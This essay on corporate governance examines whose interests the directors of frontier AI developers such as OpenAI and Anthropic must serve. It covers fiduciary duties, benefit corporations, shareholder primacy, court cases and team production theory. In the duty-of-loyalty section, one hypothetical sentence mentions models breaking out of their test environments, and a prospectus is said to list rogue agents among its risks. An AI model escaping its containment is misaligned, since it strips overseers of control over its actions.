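# To whom the directors of a frontier AI developer should owe their duties

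## What a fiduciary duty is, and what AI developers have promised

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to use entrusted power for another person or for a set purpose. A lawyer is a fiduciary for a client, and a guardian is one for a child. Company directors are also fiduciaries. They control money and decisions that do not belong to them, and they may not use that control for themselves. Lawyers have argued for about a century over whom directors should serve. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have revived this argument because several of them say they work for humanity while raising money from investors who expect a return.

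In 2018 OpenAI wrote in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic's wording is more guarded. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity. The company must balance that benefit against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Google DeepMind has a similar mission statement, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but it is part of Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes as a traditional for-profit corporation.

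All three developers name humanity, but each gives it a different legal position. OpenAI's sentence ranks humanity first. Anthropic's formula makes humanity's benefit one of several things to weigh. Google DeepMind mentions humanity in a mission statement, while its parent company's directors have the usual duties of directors in an ordinary corporation. Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, argues that these differences have mattered little in practice because all three companies resolve tensions in favor of financial interest. Even if that is true of their conduct so far, the legal differences determine who could object to it and on what grounds.

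OpenAI's sentence was less odd when the company wrote it, because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) set it up as a non-stock corporation, meaning a company without shareholders, so there were no investors whose interests could compete with humanity's. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to its *Our structure*. The competition from investors is now about to grow. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI had taken the first step toward selling shares to the public, a week after Anthropic disclosed that it had done the same. Anthropic is set to become the most valuable company of its legal type, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

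### Who does what in a company

Shareholders, often called stockholders in US documents, own the company's shares. They usually elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers, but they do not run the company. The directors together form the board, which has legal authority over the company's business. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves major transactions and can overrule management. Officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, run the company from day to day and owe it fiduciary duties much as directors do. Trustees hold property or powers under a trust, either for named people or for a purpose. Anthropic has both directors and trustees. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its directors.

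Before a developer releases a new AI model, researchers test it, officers propose a launch date, and the board or one of its committees may ask for more evidence or stop the launch. Shareholders generally learn of the decision when everybody else does. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has the power to stop a launch. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but pointed out that the public still does not know when or why the committee made those requests.

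### The duties of care and loyalty

US corporate law divides a director's fiduciary duty into two main parts.

The duty of care requires directors to decide with adequate information and attention. Directors breach it if they approve a model's release without asking for the results of its dangerous-capability tests. Kolter's testimony includes an everyday example of this care. On many occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, and the request itself delayed the model.

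The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the proper beneficiary or purpose, and not for themselves. A director who votes for an early release because a company she owns has a contract that depends on it breaches this duty, even if she has read the test results carefully. Loyalty also includes an oversight duty, which requires directors to set up monitoring of serious risks and respond to warnings. A board that knowingly ignored repeated reports of models breaking out of their test environments could be disloyal even if no director profited.

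A duty of loyalty is incomplete until it is clear to whom directors owe it. What the duty of care requires also depends on whom they serve. A board that serves investors needs to know which harms could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. To have "adequate information", a board that serves humanity also needs to know about harms that would never cost the company anything.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must act with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. These terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which sets out the conditions on which the state agreed not to object to the company's October 2025 restructuring. The for-profit company beneath the Foundation has its own board, with its own duties.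 According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. They can therefore owe different duties in each role, and the memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference.

### Five questions inside one

People ask "To whom do the directors owe their duties?" to mean at least five different things, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to the rest.

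1. Whose interests count? The candidates include the shareholders, everyone who contributes to the firm, everyone it affects, and humanity as a whole.

2. What must the directors do about those interests? They might have to maximize one interest, weigh several, or consider one and ignore the others. OpenAI's for-profit company has a rule of the last kind, limited to safety and security issues.

3. How strictly does a court review the decision? US judges do not normally substitute their own view for the board's. Under the business judgment rule they presume that an informed, disinterested, good-faith decision should stand.

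4. Who may sue? Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. When directors breach their duties the claim usually belongs to the company, which the same directors control, so the law allows shareholders to sue on the company's behalf. This is a derivative suit, and any money it recovers normally goes to the company. A person whom an AI system has injured may have a claim against the company for the injury, but that is a different claim from one against the directors for breach of fiduciary duty.

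5. Who appoints and removes the directors? A director whose seat depends on investors has a reason to please them, whatever duties the law attaches to the seat.

OpenAI's 2018 sentence addresses only one item on the list, whose interests count. It gives directors no method for turning humanity's interests into a decision about a release date, sets no standard for how closely a judge should review that decision, and gives no one a right to sue. For the nonprofit, Delaware's attorney general, elected by the voters of a state of about a million people, fills that last gap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

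The answers can also conflict. One company might bind its directors to humanity but let investors choose them. Another might leave its directors with ordinary duties to shareholders but fill the board with people who care a great deal about safety. The wording of the duty alone does not determine which company would be safer, so every theory of directors' duties needs a separate answer to each of the five questions.

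### Three legal forms

An ordinary corporation issues shares and can pursue any lawful activity without naming a public purpose. Its directors may spend money on safety, but they normally have to be able to explain how the spending benefits the company and its shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run the platform.

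A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit business with shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation must name a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, under a Delaware rule that Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes in full. The listed examples so far, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. (California law, confusingly, uses the same name for a kind of charity.)

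A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its profits to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duty to its purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. A nonprofit can still be wealthy. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) ranked it as the largest American charity.

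The table is current as of late 2026. "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has recorded the legal form of most of these companies. It also traced the history of xAI, which Musk founded and which became SpaceX's AI business.

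| Developer | Legal form | Stated public purpose | Where the purpose appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit (Delaware) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI Group PBC | PBC (Delaware) | Same as the Foundation's | Certificate of incorporation |
| Anthropic | PBC (Delaware) | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Certificate of incorporation |
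| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Google DeepMind's mission page |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Its legal form requires none | – |
| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | Ordinary corporation; xAI gave up benefit status in 2024 | Its legal form requires none | – |

### Which promises bind the directors

The right-hand column matters most, but the word "charter" can make it confusing. In corporate law, a company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, the document its founders file with the state to create it. (Some states call it the articles of incorporation.) That charter binds the directors, but a mission page or a document merely titled "Charter" might not. The sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity appears in the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of the principles by which OpenAI intends to carry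 out its mission.

When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, it printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, as ABC News reported, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

OpenAI's case is less simple because its Charter has been tied more closely to legally binding documents at some times than at others. Under the operating agreement of its 2019 for-profit subsidiary, the contract that governs such a company, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier). The 2025 restructuring replaced that subsidiary with OpenAI Group PBC, whose certificate of incorporation contains the mission but omits at least one of the Charter's main commitments. This is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project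 shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally.

The Charter could still matter in two ways. First, OpenAI made promises about it to state officials. The Delaware Department of Justice says it secured a commitment that the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. The California memorandum is weaker on its face. It requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. A breach would give the attorneys general grounds to object, but a promise to a regulator is not a fiduciary duty. Second, courts could use the Charter to interpret the mission. Frazier notes that courts in both states may look at outside evidence when deciding whether an organization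 has kept to its articles, so a judge unsure what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity could turn to the Charter.

Texts outside the certificate are also easy to change. The management scholar Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. By June 2026 OpenAI (2026) was saying that five newer principles guided its work. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compared these with the 2018 Charter and found that OpenAI had moved from commitments about its own conduct toward suggestions for the whole industry.

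A certificate can change too, though the company has to file the amendment with the state, and shareholders normally vote on it. The programmer Willison (2026) compared copies of Anthropic's certificates and found that in the 2021 version the company promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents. xAI had no outside body with a similar role. It became a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the PBC, in 2023 and ended that status by amendment in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, before news of the change became public.

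## Shareholder primacy: directors serve the investors

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the company for the benefit of its shareholders. It is the usual rule for ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose other legal forms partly to avoid it. Its defenders argue for a division of labor in which directors look after the company's value while legislators, regulators and contracts protect everyone else. Few of them think investors matter more than other people.

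### Why directors should serve shareholders alone

Most people who deal with a company know in advance what it owes them. Employees have a wage, lenders have an interest rate and suppliers have a price. Shareholders get whatever remains after the company has paid everybody else, which makes them its residual claimants. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, from Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, gave the example of a company worth $100 that owes its creditors $70, leaving the shareholders with a claim worth $30. If the company's value falls to $60, the creditors with priority collect the full $50 they are owed, the other creditors share $10 of the $20 they are owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

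The first $30 of any loss therefore falls on the shareholders alone, and they keep every dollar above $70. The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel built their defense of primacy on this point in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). A lender who will collect $40 either way has little reason to care whether the company is worth $100 or $150, and may prefer that it take no risks. Shareholders gain or lose with each change in the company's value, so they have the best reason to want directors to decide well.

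Serving one group also makes directors easier to judge. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that a manager who must serve two groups is accountable to neither. The economist Michael Jensen likewise argued in 2001 that a manager told to maximize several things at once has in effect no objective, because the goals conflict and the manager can't decide how much of one to give up for another. He proposed maximizing only the firm's long-run market value. Directors could still treat employees and customers well as a means to that end.

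Suppose a board delays an AI model for six months and loses a large customer. A board that serves only shareholders has to explain how the delay will pay off, perhaps through fewer lawsuits or a better reputation with hospitals and banks, while one that also serves employees, users and the nation can justify almost any decision. But a company's results are a good measure of how its directors handle risk only when the risks materialize often. A board that runs a 1% risk of disaster every year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for a decade, so the company's results over that time probably won't reveal the risk.

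On a strict view of shareholder primacy, people outside the company depend on regulation and contract for protection. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view from the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman and applies it to workers whom AI replaces. Under this view, these workers have only the rights that employment law and their contracts give them, and the directors owe them no loyalty.

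The economist Milton Friedman gave this division of labor a political justification. Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, or than the company's interests justify, is spending shareholders' money if profits fall and customers' money if prices rise. He compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, with no election and no separation of powers. He also argued that skill at running a company does not make an executive an expert on inflation or poverty.

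Friedman's position was less absolute than its reputation. He thought executives should make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", including ethical custom as well as law. He also accepted that people could set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose. By this reasoning, a developer may put safety ahead of profit if its investors agree to this from the start.

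Friedman's comparison with taxation is weaker when a board is deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model than in the cases he had in mind. Holding the model back costs shareholders money, but releasing it may impose a risk on millions of people who have never dealt with the company. In Friedman's ideal market, by contrast, "no individual can coerce any other". He would presumably have left it to governments to decide which risks companies may impose, so the case for shareholder primacy is only as strong as the regulation that accompanies it.

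Delaware law requires directors to obey regulation even when breaking it would be profitable. Easterbrook and Fischel once argued that managers not only may but should violate economic regulations when the profit exceeds the penalty. Laster rejected this idea outright, because directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation while knowingly breaking the law to make it money. If a statute requires a developer to test a model before release, its directors may not skip the test, even if the fine is small.

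### What the courts decided

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million and could expect a profit of more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, decided to pay no more special dividends for the time being. He wanted to roughly double the factory, build an iron smelter and cut the price of its cars from $440 to $360, which meant giving up at least $48 million. He said his ambition was to employ more people and "spread the benefits of this industrial system". John and Horace Dodge, minority shareholders, sued.

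The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. The court accepted incidental generosity, such as a hospital for employees, but objected to "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". It upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million but refused to stop the company's expansion, noting that judges are not business experts and that companies often have to plan for a long future. Ford had the same philanthropic motives for keeping the cash and for expanding, but he could defend only the expansion on business grounds.

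In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986), Revlon's directors had two bidders for the company and favored the investment firm Forstmann Little, partly because it promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had recently given its shareholders in exchange for some of their stock. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may consider groups other than stockholders only if stockholders get some rationally related benefit. Looking after lenders can help a company that will need to borrow again, but it doesn't help shareholders who are about to sell their shares for cash. Once the directors had decided to sell the company, their duty was therefore to get the highest price.

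For a developer organized as an ordinary corporation, the law is strictest under Revlon. While the company stays independent, its board can treat safety research as an investment in the company's future, but in a cash auction it cannot accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder has a better safety record.

The third case involved the classified-ads site craigslist, whose controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, kept most listings free as a public service. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it. In response, Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, changed the board's election rules so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself, issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes buying a large block of shares prohibitively expensive. They said the pill would protect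 craigslist's culture after their deaths.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler canceled the pill. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Chandler added that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders. He also canceled the new shares but upheld the election rules, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson.

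Chandler also explained that directors normally need to show little. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not question directors' rational belief that a charitable gift, higher pay or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit shareholders. But judges examine poison pills more closely. Newmark and Buckmaster openly said that they did not want to maximize craigslist's value, and they made no serious attempt to prove that their culture made it more profitable.

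### How much profit directors may give up

Law professors disagree about how much freedom these decisions leave directors. Einer Elhauge argued in 2005 that directors have always had some discretion to sacrifice profit in the public interest. Judges cannot reliably tell a sacrifice from a long-term investment, so a rule that protects long-term investments also protects sacrifices. Elhauge welcomed this result because it lets directors respond to the same moral and social pressures that restrain people who run their own businesses.

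Lynn Stout argued that *Dodge* was really about a controlling shareholder's treatment of minority shareholders, and that the judges did not need their famous sentence to decide the case. Rhee (2023) also calls the remark gratuitous. Stout read *Revlon* as a narrow rule for companies that are changing hands. She thought US law did not require directors to maximize shareholder value outside that situation.

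Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued in 2015 that advocates of corporate social responsibility were pretending that directors need not treat stockholder welfare as their only end. In his view, directors have wide discretion but may use it to serve other interests only as a means to that end. Miller (2023) calls it "shocking" that eminent professors still describe the question as unsettled decades after *Revlon*.

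Much of the disagreement disappears once the standard of conduct, which sets out what directors should do, is separated from the standard of review, which judges use to decide whether to intervene. Elhauge is right that judges will allow many sacrifices of profit, and Strine is right that the standard of conduct requires directors to serve shareholders. A developer's board may therefore spend very large sums on safety if it honestly and rationally believes that the company will benefit in the long run, but it may not conclude that a delay will leave shareholders permanently poorer and order it anyway for humanity's sake. Directors who want more safety than that have to present it as good business, and directors who sincerely follow the standard of conduct will go no further than the business case supports.

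### An invented release decision

The following example uses invented numbers to find that stopping point. A developer's equity, the total value of its shares, is E = $900 billion. Releasing a new model would earn its shareholders B = $20 billion, but has a probability p = 1% of causing L = $10 trillion in harm to people and businesses around the world. For simplicity, the release has no other benefit, and the company must pay for the harm until its money runs out.

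Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares, but the company's victims cannot claim the shareholders' homes or savings. The shareholders' expected loss is p × E = $9 billion, so the release leaves them $11 billion better off on average. Society's expected loss is p × L = $100 billion, which makes the release $80 billion worse for society than doing nothing. If the harm occurred, the company's entire equity would cover 9% of the damage.

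The release's expected value is positive for shareholders if the probability of harm is below B ÷ E, or about 2.2%, but positive for society only if the probability is below B ÷ L, or 0.2%. If the probability is between those figures, a board that calculates correctly and does its duty to shareholders will approve a release that does more harm than good on average.

Limited liability distorts spending on safeguards too. Reducing the possible harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $90 billion to society and nothing to shareholders, because either amount would wipe them out. Halving the probability of harm would be worth $50 billion to society but only $4.5 billion to shareholders. A board that counts only shareholders' gains and losses would refuse to spend $5 billion to halve that probability.

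But many large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. Suppose the developer's shareholders do, and a third of the harm would fall on their other holdings. Their expected loss is then $9 billion plus 1% of $3.33 trillion, or about $42 billion, and the release no longer pays. (Compensation from the developer to those other companies would reduce this to about $39 billion.) The shareholders would oppose the release if their other holdings bore more than 11% of the harm.

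| Losses that directors count | Expected loss | Average result of release |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' losses on this company alone | $9 billion | $11 billion gain |
| Shareholders' losses on all their holdings | About $42 billion | About $22 billion loss |
| Everyone's losses | $100 billion | $80 billion loss |

Diversification only partly aligns shareholders' interests with society's. If the release earned $50 billion, diversified shareholders would favor it, although society would still lose $50 billion on average. Many harms, including the deaths of people who own and buy little, also barely affect a portfolio.

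### Shareholders as people, and as owners of everything

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales want companies to maximize the welfare of their shareholders instead of the market value of the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. Friedman's division of labor works well if companies can make money and somebody else can repair the damage afterward. But repair is often impossible or wasteful. Not burning coal, for example, is cheaper than removing the pollution from the air. An AI developer can likewise withhold a dangerous model far more cheaply than its shareholders could use their dividends to undo the harm. Hart and Zingales therefore want directors to follow all of their shareholders' preferences, not only the financial ones. In the release example, a shareholder with no other investments might still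 vote against the release because she does not want to profit from a 1% chance of catastrophe.

Hart and Zingales also explain why public companies tend to abandon such preferences, a process they call amoral drift. A bidder offers a good price for a "clean" company, intending to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Each small shareholder knows her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible and sells. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier themselves to keep the bidder away. Founders can resist this drift with protective charter provisions, shares that carry extra votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

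At private AI companies, the pressure on directors may come from employees who own equity and from suppliers such as Microsoft. The Harvard chapter gives these groups more weight because a developer cannot easily replace its researchers or its computing power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it faced no takeover bid, but employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and Altman was back within days. An employee whose wealth is mostly stock in her employer has interests close to those of the investors in the first row of the table, whatever else she may care about.

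Friedman objected to a precursor of the shareholder-welfare idea in 1970, when activists were asking General Motors shareholders to vote for social goals. He argued that if the activists won, some shareholders would be spending the money of others who disagreed. The result of a shareholder vote also depends on how preferences are counted. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but held a majority of the votes, because his shares carried ten votes each. A ballot of Meta's shareholders would mostly have recorded what he wanted, and people who owned no shares could not have voted.

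James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to establish the second row of the table as a legal duty. He argued that sensible investors diversify, that a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the economy, and that Meta's directors therefore had no right to increase Meta's profits at the economy's expense. His complaint drew on press reports that Meta had pursued user engagement despite internal evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health. He also accused the directors of a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock.

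Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. Meta's directors admitted that they managed the company for its shareholders as Meta shareholders, and said the law required it. Laster agreed that directors owe duties to shareholders only as owners of the company they direct. In *Revlon*, the Delaware Supreme Court had not let the directors protect noteholders as noteholders, even though many of them were probably still shareholders. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who is also an employee, a customer or an investor in other companies is owed duties only as a shareholder.

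Laster also doubted that the change would be an improvement. Someone who owns every company in an industry gains if the companies all produce less and charge more, so directors who served diversified owners might behave like a cartel. This could have a benefit in AI, because an investor with stakes in several frontier developers would want them to race less, which might mean longer safety tests as well as higher prices. But investors hold different portfolios, so directors would have to decide whose interests to serve. Judges would then have to decide whether a company's business had harmed the economy as a whole.

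In Laster's view, McRitchie's strongest argument was about externalities, meaning effects on others that a company does not pay for. Laster took them seriously but thought corporate law was the wrong tool for addressing them. A company that disliked a stricter duty in Delaware could incorporate in another state.

A developer that wants the stricter duty can still adopt it, because Delaware lets a corporation alter its directors' duties in its certificate of incorporation. Laster drafted sample clauses, including one that would require directors to manage the business for diversified investors and another that would confine the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Either clause would give a board a legal reason to refuse the release in the example. Unless the founders include such a clause at the beginning, though, adding it requires the consent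 of the people who already control the company.

### When the company can pay for the harm, and when it cannot

The safety argument for shareholder primacy is stronger than the release example suggests, because it does not depend on directors' goodwill. If the law makes developers pay in full for the harm their models cause, every accident reduces the company's value, and directors have a clear duty to prevent accidents that would cost more than the precautions. Shareholders can vote out directors who fail in this duty and can sue them, including when a board has ignored warnings of serious risk. No other group has both these powers and a financial reason to use them.

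Shareholder primacy works if the company can pay for the harm it causes. A developer worth $900 billion could compensate every victim of a $5 billion harm. A 1% chance of that harm has the same expected cost to shareholders as to society, $50 million, so a board that serves only investors will buy the same safeguards as one that serves everybody.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that investors want to hear about many dangers. It devotes 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, to risks that include catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, complains that the filing treats these risks only as possible costs to Anthropic. This may matter little for harms that lead to successful lawsuits, since the company then has to pay for them. But there are other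 harms the company never has to pay for. One of Chakravorti's examples is a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and it is hard to see whom the doctor would sue.

Liability also stops working as a deterrent once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Victims who won a $10 trillion judgment against the developer in the example would collect no more than if they had won $900 billion. A struggling company also has more reason to take such risks than a healthy one. If the developer's equity fell to $200 billion, the release would benefit its shareholders at any probability of harm up to 10%. And after the worst accidents, there might be no functioning court or nobody left to sue.

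No insurer could plausibly cover $10 trillion, so protection against harm on that scale has to come mainly from rules that apply before release. Strine used to tell critics of corporations to seek that kind of regulation and leave directors' duties alone. By 2021, as Laster notes, he had concluded that corporate power was making such regulation less effective, and he was calling for much wider use of public benefit corporations. His later view is a serious problem for primacy, because directors whose only aim is the company's value have a reason to lobby against the rules that are supposed to protect everyone else.

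## Team production: directors arbitrate among contributors

Many contributors to a company have no contract that settles what the company owes them, though the case for shareholder primacy assumes that everyone except the shareholders has one. A researcher may spend years learning one developer's unpublished methods, and a supplier may build a data center around that developer's needs. These are firm-specific investments, which would be worth much less anywhere else. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) argues that boards exist to protect everyone who makes such investments, including the shareholders. The paper builds on nearly three decades of economic research into why people who depend on each other's work hold back.

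### Why contributors hold back

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz defined team production as work that combines several types of resource, owned by more than one person, into a product that is not the sum of separate contributions. In Blair and Stout's example of a new drug, one scientist identifies the active ingredient, a second designs the production method and a third tests for side effects, and nobody can say how much of the finished drug each of them made. If the scientists agree on fixed shares at the start, each can slack off and still collect, but if they leave the division until later, they will waste time and money fighting over it.

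Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who pays the others their market wage and keeps whatever is left, which gives the monitor a strong reason to catch slackers. Blair and Stout objected that this works only if the workers are interchangeable. Someone who will never earn more than the going wage has no reason to learn skills that only one employer can use.

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that when nobody can observe individual effort, no contract can both prevent slacking and divide the whole output among the team's members. If ten people share the proceeds equally, one who works less saves all of the effort but bears only a tenth of the loss. The team could agree that nobody gets paid unless output reaches a target, but then the money from a near miss has to go to someone outside the team. That outsider must have no control over the work, because otherwise she could bribe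 one member to slack and then keep the proceeds herself.

Firm-specific investment makes the problem worse, as the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales showed with a two-person model that Blair and Stout adopted. In an invented example, a research group and a computing supplier must each spend $40 million on work that has no use outside their joint project. If both do, the project will bring in $100 million, $20 million more than they spent. The work is too uncertain for a contract to specify what each must do.

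Suppose the research group controls the proceeds. Once the supplier has spent its $40 million, the group needs to offer only enough to keep the supplier from leaving, which could be almost nothing because the supplier's investment is worthless elsewhere. A supplier that foresees this will not invest, and the project will not happen. If the supplier has control instead, the research group faces the same risk. Even the party in control may do less than it should, because it can sell the project to a third party instead of finishing its share of the work.

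Sharing control does not solve the problem either. If the two sides bargain after the work is done and the quarrel costs more than $20 million, at least one of them will lose money. If they agree on equal shares in advance, neither will make an extra effort that costs $8 million and raises revenue by $12 million, because whoever makes it gets back only $6 million.

### Handing control to a board

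Rajan and Zingales suggested giving control to an outsider who makes no firm-specific investment. If the outsider charges $2 million, $98 million remains, and both sides will take part as long as each expects to receive more than $40 million.

Blair and Stout thought that people who form a public corporation do much the same thing. The contributors give up control of what they put in and what they produce. The corporation, a separate legal person, owns the assets and holds any earnings it has not paid out, so it is the outsider that Holmström's contract requires. The board decides how to use those assets and has the last word in disputes. No contributor can give it orders, and the directors would not have to comply even if every shareholder voted to pay a dividend or dismiss an executive. Founders lose control too. Apple's board took away Steve Jobs's management responsibilities in 1985,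 nine years after he co-founded the company.

Directors owe their duty to the corporation itself. Blair and Stout interpret its interests as the joint welfare of everyone who makes a firm-specific investment and agrees to let the board settle disputes. They found support in *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe Communications* (1991). The directors of a company close to insolvency had refused a risky strategy that its shareholders wanted, because it endangered creditors. A Delaware judge approved of the refusal and said the board's obligation was to the "community of interest that sustained the corporation". This reasoning would let the board of a struggling AI developer refuse a gamble that would benefit only its shareholders. But in *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent company, even one close to insolvency, must manage it for the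 benefit of its shareholders.

The board has to divide the surplus so that every essential contributor does at least slightly better by staying than by leaving. In the example, even a split of $57 million and $41 million would meet this requirement, whichever side got more. Blair and Stout do not promise fair shares, and they expect political power to influence who gets what. They also think boards seldom need to intervene, because contributors who want to avoid a board decision will moderate their demands. Even if careless directors wasted half of the $18 million surplus, the contributors would still be better off than if the project had never happened.

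Blair and Stout give several reasons why directors might arbitrate honestly. The duty of loyalty forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense, they want to keep their seats and reputations, and social norms encourage people in positions of trust to be trustworthy. These constraints are fairly weak, and Stout later conceded that board governance makes it harder to keep managers faithful, but she argued that in exchange it encourages people to invest.

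### Who is on a developer's team

Executives, employees and shareholders are the core of Blair and Stout's team. In *Team Production Revisited*, a largely admiring reassessment, Bratton (2021) agrees with them that who else belongs depends on the facts and is for the board to decide. At a frontier developer, the board would have to ask whether a contributor has made a firm-specific investment, which makes it vulnerable, and whether it can withhold something the company still needs, which gives it power. Some contributors are much more vulnerable than powerful, or the reverse.

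Researchers make firm-specific investments when they learn a developer's code, unpublished results and ways of working, but most of their skill is portable. Although they can't take back past work, they can withhold future work, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a job market so strong that OpenAI employees who left would not have been out of work for long. Researchers are clearly on the team, but the best-known ones need a board's protection less than the theory supposes. An administrator who knows only the company's internal systems may need it more.

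It is harder to say whether suppliers belong to the team. Bratton doubts that an ordinary long-term lender does, because a lender negotiates a nearly complete contract and can enforce repayment. A supplier of goods made for one company is a better candidate. By that test, a chipmaker that sells the same processors to every developer is outside the team, while a company that builds a data center to one developer's specifications may be inside it. Either could stop a developer's work if its contract let it cut off supplies. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI.

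An investor's cash could be used elsewhere until the company spends it, and after that it is sunk. One shareholder can sell her shares at a reasonable price, but if all tried to sell at once, they would lose much of their investment. Investors can still withhold the next round of funding. Strategic investors, such as Microsoft in OpenAI and Google and Amazon in Anthropic, also have other businesses that depend on success in AI. *Amoral Drift* notes that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value because investors feared it was losing the AI race. A strategic investor may therefore want a quick release more than its shareholding alone would suggest.

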